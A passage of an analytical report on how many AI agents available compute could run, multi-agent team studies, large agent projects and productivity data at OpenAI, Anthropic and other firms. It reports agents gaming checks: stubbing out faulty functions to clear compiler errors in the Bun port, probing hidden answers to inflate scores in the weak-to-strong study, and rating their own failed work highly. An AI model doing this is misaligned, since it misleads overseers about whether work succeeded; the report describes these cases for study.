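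Epoch AI's combined median estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that spread comes from converting tokens to workdays, since the choice of conversion can move the estimate from 240,000 to 8 million. Conversions based on human thinking speed overstate the tokens a model needs for some tasks and understate them for others. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator would think while doing it, but on METR's tasks it uses 3 to 33 times as many as a person would think in the same number of hours. The daily token total is also uncertain by about a factor of ten, mainly because OpenAI doesn't disclose how large GPT-5 is or how fully it uses its chips.

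At 50 tokens per second around the clock, one GPT-5 instance would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, so producing 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 4.4 million instances running at once. The 7 million figure is not a count of simultaneous instances. Each instance's daily output would equal between half a human workday and 18 workdays, depending on how tokens are converted to human labor.

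### Why this is not seven million jobs

Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that models can do, and most jobs also contain tasks that they can't. The estimate also excludes the human labor needed to use the output. At GDPval's ratio of review time to working time, checking the output of 7 million digital workers would take about 1.9 million people working full time.

The 19 trillion tokens are an estimate of what OpenAI was already producing, mostly for ChatGPT users. OpenAI would have had to stop serving its customers to put all 7 million digital workers on a new project.

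Even a small share of them could matter in a narrow field. Epoch AI notes that 7 million is tiny compared with the world's workforce but very large compared with the number of AI researchers, and estimates that frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. Even the bottom of its interval, 400,000, is 40 times that headcount. If models could do a researcher's whole job, a developer could greatly expand its research effort by diverting a few percent of its chips.

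### Other ways to count

Older estimates divided a developer's computing power by that of a human brain. OpenAI has 10²⁵ calculations a day available, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ per second, that equals about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes this figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger than 100,000.

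Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the brain method counts brains that run all day and night, while Epoch AI's workers have eight-hour days. Counted in eight-hour days, 116,000 brains equal about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million. The brain method also depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power, and it assumes that models use computing power as efficiently as brains do.

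Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses prices to estimate how many workers chips could replace. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. That would rent an H100 chip for half an hour, so each hour of expert work needs about half an hour on one chip. Milkweed puts the world's supply at the end of 2024 at four million H100 equivalents, enough for eight million hours of work every hour. Milkweed therefore claims that these chips could replace only about 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers, even if models could do all of their work.

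Chips that run around the clock would replace 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 2.4% of knowledge workers. The true figure is probably higher, because API prices include the provider's profit as well as the cost of the chips.

At Milkweed's rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips would equal about 2.9 million eight-hour workers, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 2.4 to 24 million. Both estimates base their conversion on METR's software tasks, so they are not independent. Milkweed also projects that chips could cover 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027 if running costs fall at least tenfold a year. A tenfold yearly fall is the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

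Forecasts about future systems often assume that a developer will run the finished model on the chips that trained it. Karnofsky used this method to reach several hundred million copies. In general form,

workers = (training compute ÷ training time) ÷ (compute per token × tokens per second per worker)

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations over 100 days, and the model uses 5 × 10¹¹ calculations to produce each token. If the chips stay as busy as they were in training, they can produce 4.6 million tokens per second. That matches the combined speed of about 550,000 people thinking, or four million people typing. If the model uses ten times as many tokens as a person to reach the same result, both figures fall by a factor of ten. For the first human-level systems, this and similar methods give estimates ranging from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of workers.

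The method can also underestimate the number of instances, because a developer can rent chips in addition to using its own. If its model could do any remote job, the developer could afford to outbid most other customers for those chips.

### An update for 2026

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI's output grew at that rate for a year after the 2025 estimate, it would rise from 19 trillion tokens a day to about 65 trillion. With everything else unchanged, the median estimate would rise from 7 million digital workers to 24 million, and its interval would span 1.4 million to about a billion.

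Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a new version of GDPval while using 22% fewer output tokens. If the same reduction held for other work, the same number of output tokens would cover about 28% more of it.

The length of the text that agents work with has a larger effect than either. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with a model like Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The last column converts the tokens into workdays at METR's rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday.

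| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

The same chips support 40 times as many workers on short requests as on long ones. Coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens, so the lowest row is probably the best guide to long agent projects. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate accounted for request length only through a rough figure for how fully OpenAI uses its chips.

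### A fleet in use

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time on its most-used internal platform in September 2026. If each wrote 50 tokens per second continuously, together they would produce about 130 billion tokens a day, less than 1% of Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI a year earlier. At METR's rates, 130 billion tokens equals 16,000 to 160,000 human workdays. The true output is lower because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools and tests.

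This count doesn't measure how much of the agents' work was usable or whether so many could help on a single job. It also excludes Anthropic's other internal platforms and everything its customers run. But it covers tens of thousands of agents that were actually running at one company, while the estimates of millions describe how many agents chips could support if they did nothing else.

### Limits on supply

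Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the supply of chips is growing 3.4-fold. It puts possible demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. At METR's rates, that is enough to run between 0.125 and 1.25 digital workers per employee.

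If every engineer who uses AI daily matched that, and their agents worked with long documents, the GB200 and GB300 chips could not meet demand at the upper end of the range. Anthropic has already cut usage quotas during peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times.

Electricity is also a constraint. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its server and cooling roughly double that, so the 480,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would need around 670 megawatts. If that number grew 3.4-fold within a year using the same chips, they would need about 2,300 megawatts. More efficient chips reduce the need, but a company still has to find a site with enough power. According to Diario TI, OpenAI and Cerebras will add 750 megawatts of capacity for fast responses under an agreement announced in January 2026, in stages that run to 2028.

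Developers also need chips to train new models. OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing power to serve existing ones. Moving all of it to that purpose would raise the 7 million digital workers to about 16 million, but would halt work on better models. Epoch AI describes the trade-off with a simple formula, in which T is the computing power spent on training, I is the power spent on running the model, and c measures how far more training can replace more running:

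output ∝ I · Tᶜ

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. If so, doubling the number of chips quadruples output, because the developer can run twice as many copies of a model that uses each chip twice as efficiently. For a fixed number of chips, output is highest when they are split evenly between training and running models, which is close to OpenAI's actual split. The formula assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and in practice the trade-off holds only over a limited range. Within that range, a developer that used all its chips for today's tasks would get more done now but fall behind rivals that kept training.

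## Projects that put many agents on one job

Thirty thousand agents can work independently on thirty thousand separate tasks. If they share one job, they have to divide it up, pass on what they learn and avoid undoing each other's changes. This coordination takes tokens and time, so a thousand instances do a thousand times the work of one only if the job needs almost none of it. Controlled tests have measured this overhead among a handful of agents, and Anthropic staff have published accounts of three large projects in 2026, with between nine and 64 agents.

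### One agent or a team on the same budget

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it used more tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave single agents and teams of up to four the same tools, instructions and limits on reasoning. They ran nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six tests.

The study compared four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a program joins the answers without comparing them. A centralized team has a coordinating agent that hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the members debate one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its members also message each other directly. The table gives average success rates.

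| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis gained from using several agents because the work divides into separate parts. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about regulation, and a coordinator then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, consist of a few steps that depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the agent doing the crafting had instant access to both.

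Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tests and team types. The small losses on software repairs are within the margin of error, since each model and team type attempted only 20 of those tasks.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If that is right, teams will become less useful as models improve. But the best team still gained slightly on the office tasks, where single agents were well above the threshold. After accounting for having only six tests, they treat the effect of team size that underlies this threshold as a tendency and not a confirmed result.

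Teams also talk a great deal. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Centralized teams took 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. On an equal budget of 4,800 tokens, that leaves about 670 tokens of reasoning per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fit the formula

turns = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

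By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, 22 times as many as a single agent took. The fit pools data from small teams of different types, so it is a poor guide to projects in which most agents never exchange messages.

The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Teams that communicated succeeded about as often overall as single agents, but had only a third to a fifth as many successes per token. This is possible only if the messages between agents were not counted in the reasoning budget. The gain in financial analysis would then have required extra tokens.

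Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported advantages of agent teams come from computation that was not counted. On questions that require linking several facts, single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens. They reason from information theory that a message between agents can lose information about the original problem but cannot add any, so an agent that sees everything has the advantage. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the buyer spends more.

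Tran and Kiela also found that model providers' budget controls, particularly for Gemini 2.5, can exaggerate the gains from teams. In Kim and colleagues' financial test, Google's models gained the most from centralized teams, at 164%. OpenAI's models still gained 70%, so a fault in Google's controls could not explain the whole effect.

Coordination can also cancel the gain in speed. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), multi-agent systems took 13 times as long to respond as single agents.

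### Errors and team size

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams of agents amplified errors 17.2-fold. This figure is an estimate, based on token use, of the extra computing work that failures between agents cause. The failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high for independent teams (63% of tasks) as for single agents (53%).

Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. A coordinator helped most with omissions. Centralized teams, which have a coordinator, lost track of an established fact in about 8% of cases, compared with roughly 16 to 25% for single agents. Misread messages and conflicts over who does what affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

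Adding agents improved results only up to a point. In tests with teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller team size in decentralized teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit in building applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that point total token use grew faster than the team. But eight agents is not necessarily the best team size for a buyer, who cares about the cost and quality of the finished application.

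The projects that follow are far larger than these tests. The largest used 690 million output tokens, more than 140,000 times the reasoning budget for one of Kim and colleagues' tasks. On jobs of that size, a buyer may accept a higher token bill to finish months earlier.

### Three large projects

| | Bun port | C compiler | Weak-to-strong study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
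| Agents at once | About 64 | 16 | 9 |
| Elapsed time | 11 days | 2 weeks | 5 days |
| Cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | About $18,000 |
| Human role | One engineer planned the work and corrected the process | One researcher built the tests and working environment | Researchers chose the problem, score and starting directions |
| Main check | Bun's existing tests | Compiler tests and an existing compiler | Score on examples with hidden answers |

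### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month. It was originally written in Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer, and memory management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used agents to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so this is an Anthropic employee's account of Anthropic's own model.

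Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment* supports using separate agents for writing and reviewing, since agents that assessed their own work rated it highly even when they had failed.

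Within two minutes of the start of the full run, the agents were interfering with each other. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that hid or discarded other agents' unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies, 16 to each, because a separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk.

The first complete translation did not work. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow grouped by section of the program and divided among 64 agents as separate jobs. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

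Bun's tests, which make over a million checks on each main operating system, were in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Two days after the first full automated run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, but held back the official release.

The tests still missed 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One instruction ran in the test version of the program but was missing from the version that users install. An agent also left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, though some of those fixes came from later work. Willison (2026), a software developer,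 found evidence that his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code already ran on the unreleased version of Bun.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At $150 an hour, they would have cost about $900,000, five times as much as the agents plus 11 working days of Sumner's time. In elapsed time, the agents were 33 times faster. If all 64 agents had run continuously, they would have put in about 2,100 agent-workdays to replace 750 human workdays. If Sumner's estimate is right, each agent-workday therefore replaced at least a third of a human workday.

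The token counts help test the estimates in the previous section. The agents wrote about 920,000 tokens for each human workday they replaced, near the bottom of METR's range of 0.8 to 8 million. They also read 113 tokens for every one they wrote, close to the ratio in the lowest row of the table for Nvidia's chips. Each of the 64 agents wrote an average of only 11 tokens per second. At a typical speed of 50 tokens per second, they would have been writing less than a quarter of the time. Disk delays were one reason, because a single slow search could freeze the machine for minutes.

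### A C compiler from 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini described how 16 agents wrote a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 per session. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites and can build a working version of the Linux operating system.

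The agents had no coordinator. Each one claimed a task by writing a small file that marked the task as taken, then merged its finished work into the shared code. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and on reports short enough for the agents to use.

This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which behaves as a single large test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, a widely used C compiler, compile most of Linux and the agents' compiler compile a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

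The finished compiler still has serious defects:

- It relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on standard PC processors, because its own output for that part is too large.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, are unreliable.
- It cannot build every project, and its programs run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.
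- Its source code is well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these, but new features and repairs kept breaking parts that had worked. He judged that the project had nearly reached the model's limits, so more attempts by the same agents would probably not have helped much. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed with the code, according to Willison (2026). Lattner expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting and translating software, which would make design and long-term maintenance more important.

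Carlini says the project cost a fraction of what he would have charged to do the work himself, but he doesn't estimate how many hours it would have taken him. A company that needs a compiler can already use GCC for free, so the project is better evidence of what agents can build than of how much money they save.

### Nine agents on a research problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem in AI safety. A strong model learns from the often mistaken answers of a weaker one, and the task is to get the strong model to do nearly as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

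gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct answers − weak model's result)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours.

The two efforts cost about the same. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours, which comes to $16,800 at $150 an hour, compared with $18,000 for the agents and their computing. But the researchers were adjusting known methods to set a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. The gap between 23% and 97% is therefore weak evidence of what two researchers could have achieved with the same freedom.

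To get the nine agents to work on different things, Wen and colleagues gave each one a vague starting direction, such as studying the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70% of the gap. Requiring a fixed sequence of research steps also worsened their results, because it discouraged small early experiments.

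Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours. That would require far more than nine distinct research directions. It would also require experiments that can run in parallel, because a single training run took up to two hours and the agents chose each experiment partly based on the results of the previous one.

Some agents gamed the score. They could work out a hidden answer by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. In coding tasks, they ran the programs to find out which ones worked, bypassing both the weak model and the strong one. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Capping the number of submissions helped only when the cap was extremely low, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified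 the cheating entries.

The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another leading method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues report in their full account that it had recovered 78% of the original gap, so the method that recovered 97% may never have been tried at that scale.

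*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later setup in which five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on each problem for up to 48 hours. A monitor must approve their code before they train a model, and a separate evaluator keeps the test data away from them. But the agents see their scores on a shared leaderboard, so they may still find methods that suit the test better than the underlying problem.

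### What made parallel work possible

All three projects had a quick way to tell whether a change helped. People had made the tests and scores, and the stated costs exclude much of that labor. Bun's tests already existed, and GCC is the product of decades of work. Anthropic acknowledges that humans chose the problem and created the scoring rubric in the weak-to-strong study.

Agents could also work on different parts of each project at the same time, although someone often had to create those parts. Sumner sorted the compiler errors by section, Carlini used GCC to break up the Linux problem, and Wen and colleagues assigned the agents different directions. Without that preparation, Amdahl's law would soon have limited the gain from adding agents.

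Mistakes were easy to undo. The agents worked on copies of code or in isolated computing environments, so a bad change or a failed experiment wasted some tokens and time. Bun's users could keep using the old version while the new one was failing thousands of checks. A team of agents that sent payments or changed a live database would not have this protection.

Successful projects are also more likely to become public. Carlini mentions that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and that Opus 4.5 could not compile large projects. But nobody has published a list of all attempts at this scale, including the failures and their costs.

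Whether such projects are worth starting depends on that missing success rate. By the break-even rule, a $165,000 attempt that also takes 11 days of an engineer's time must succeed about 20% of the time to beat a $900,000 human project. The required rate is higher if the work is worth less than $900,000 to the buyer. That may have been true for Bun, since Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to leave it in Zig and keep fixing bugs.

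## Records from organisations that use agents

Bun's translation had a fixed goal and a million ready-made checks. Most of the work that companies now give agents has neither. Companies mainly record activity, such as agent running time, tokens and lines of code. Fewer records cover finished output, such as released software, and fewer still cover what anyone gained from it. Studies that measure activity tend to find gains several times larger than studies that measure finished output.

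### Running time and spending at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, its agents had run for less total time than its humans had worked. By October, agent use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per human workday.

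Agent-workdays measure effort, not output, and include time spent waiting for experiments. A better model can lower the count. GPT-6 Astra takes about half as long as GPT-5.6 Sol on computer-use tasks, so a team that switched to it would record about half as many agent-workdays for the same number of attempts, although more of those attempts would succeed.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. According to OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, the success rate without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the rise may come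 from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The figures for broad categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
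| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

At $150 an hour, a person's work on a three-hour task costs $450. By the break-even rule, an agent with a 46% success rate is worth trying if the attempt and its review together cost less than $207. At a 25% success rate, the limit is about $112.

OpenAI's spending on agents has grown even faster than the agents' running time. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher used about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. He suspects that the jump to $600 by late August came from early access to GPT-6 Astra. The table converts OpenAI's daily figures to yearly totals. The lower total assumes spending on 250 working days, and the higher one assumes spending on all 365 days.

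| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, August 2026 | $600 | $150,000–$219,000 |
| 90th percentile, August 2026 | $7,000 | $1.8–2.6 million |
| Median researcher, October 2026 | $2,400 | $600,000–$876,000 |
| 90th percentile, October 2026 | $23,000 | $5.8–8.4 million |

A full-time professional at $150 an hour costs $300,000 a year. Herbold notes that in March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he would be alarmed if an engineer paid $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 of tokens. Token use by OpenAI's median researcher was below Huang's figure in August and more than twice that figure in October. These are list prices, and OpenAI's own cost of running the models may be much lower.

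OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If ten people without agents are as productive as six with them, agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. Two thirds of a day's work is worth $800 at $150 an hour, or about $1,300 for a researcher paid $500,000 a year. At list prices, the median researcher's agents would cost $2,400 a day, well above either estimate of their worth.

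That calculation may undervalue the agents, because people are reluctant to trade away colleagues. In another internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Taken literally, their answers mean that the agents are worth more to each researcher than an extra engineer.

The purpose of the research is to produce better models, but so far their progress has sped up far less than the use of agents has grown. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster, over a period in which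 the use of agents grew more than tenfold. Work that agents did in October may not yet have reached a finished model, and progress might have slowed without agents.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

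Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Some staff also have little recent experience of working without AI. One told colleagues that they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

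Agents also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which would cost $1.2 million at $150 an hour. But Anthropic describes such work as long-deferred cleanup, so it had presumably not considered the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time. Valuing them at $1.2 million would therefore overstate the gain.

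The same problem affects attempts to measure code in human hours. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change to OpenAI's publicly available Codex software. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours of unaided work. If the models' estimates are right, this is strong evidence of faster coding, but it doesn't show how much the changes were worth.

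### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's internal records to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others can review before someone merges it into the main program. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year, with the help of AI.

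Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of that increase came from AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a 1.46-fold gain. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18% over all the months after adoption, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Those methods attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to month-by-month changes that affected everyone, so they probably understate an effect that grows with practice.

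The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take both findings as evidence that developers did not game the target, though they did not measure what the added code accomplished.

Tokens were a minor expense. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, up from $42 the previous July. The 1.46-fold estimate implies that AI accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, at a token cost of around $61 for each of those 14. Before the target, each pull request would have cost nearly $1,200 in developer time at $150 an hour. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's monthly usage in October was almost 60 times that of this company's developers in April.

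The company is also an unusually favorable case. It did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, and He and colleagues regard its gain as an upper bound for the industry.

### METR's trials

Developers choose how much to use AI, so even in careful comparisons of company records, an apparent effect of the tools can come from the enthusiasm of the developers who use them most. METR avoided this problem by having experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly choosing which ones they could do with AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools in the trial are now well out of date.

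METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. In its February 2026 summary, METR concluded that recent models cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably.

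Agents also make it harder to define how long a task takes. Developers often work on something else while an agent runs, so one person may finish several tasks in an afternoon even if no single task finishes sooner. A trial that times individual tasks can miss that gain, while a count of pull requests includes it.

### From lines of code to software in use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with others who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

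| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and further human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, enough of either can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25.

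If X is the amount of code, L is human effort at the next stage, both start at 1, and both carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (0.5 · X⁻³ + 0.5 · L⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. This example assumes equal weights, and the actual limit depends on how much each stage relies on human effort.

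The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use, and it measures quality only by proxies such as ratings and downloads. If releases now contain more features than they used to, a 30% rise in releases would understate the growth in finished software.

### Where the gain gets lost

#### Review

At the company that set out to double its output, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also grown, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. Reviewers also looked less closely. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still received approval without one.

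He and colleagues found that pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones did not need more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers being busy or needing more time to understand the code.

Anthropic also lists human code review as a new limit on its pace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else.

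The evidence that reviewers treat AI-written code more leniently than human code is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically reviewed at a rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. A group the study calls fleet operators had less than 30% of their pull requests reviewed. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so part of the difference probably reflects who they are rather than the agents they use.

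#### Fitting new code into old systems

AI raised developers' output by 44% in parts of the company's code created since 2022, but by 12% in older parts, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Older systems usually have more connections that a change can break, but they also used older technology, so their age may not explain the difference. METR's trials only partly fit this pattern. The 2025 slowdown occurred among developers working on mature projects, but the later recruits, whose projects included smaller and newer ones, gained less than the returning developers.

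#### Choosing what to do

Anthropic's staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and people still do most of the choosing among them. Infobae reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI in August. It also reports that researchers told the company agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close checking before anyone scales it up.

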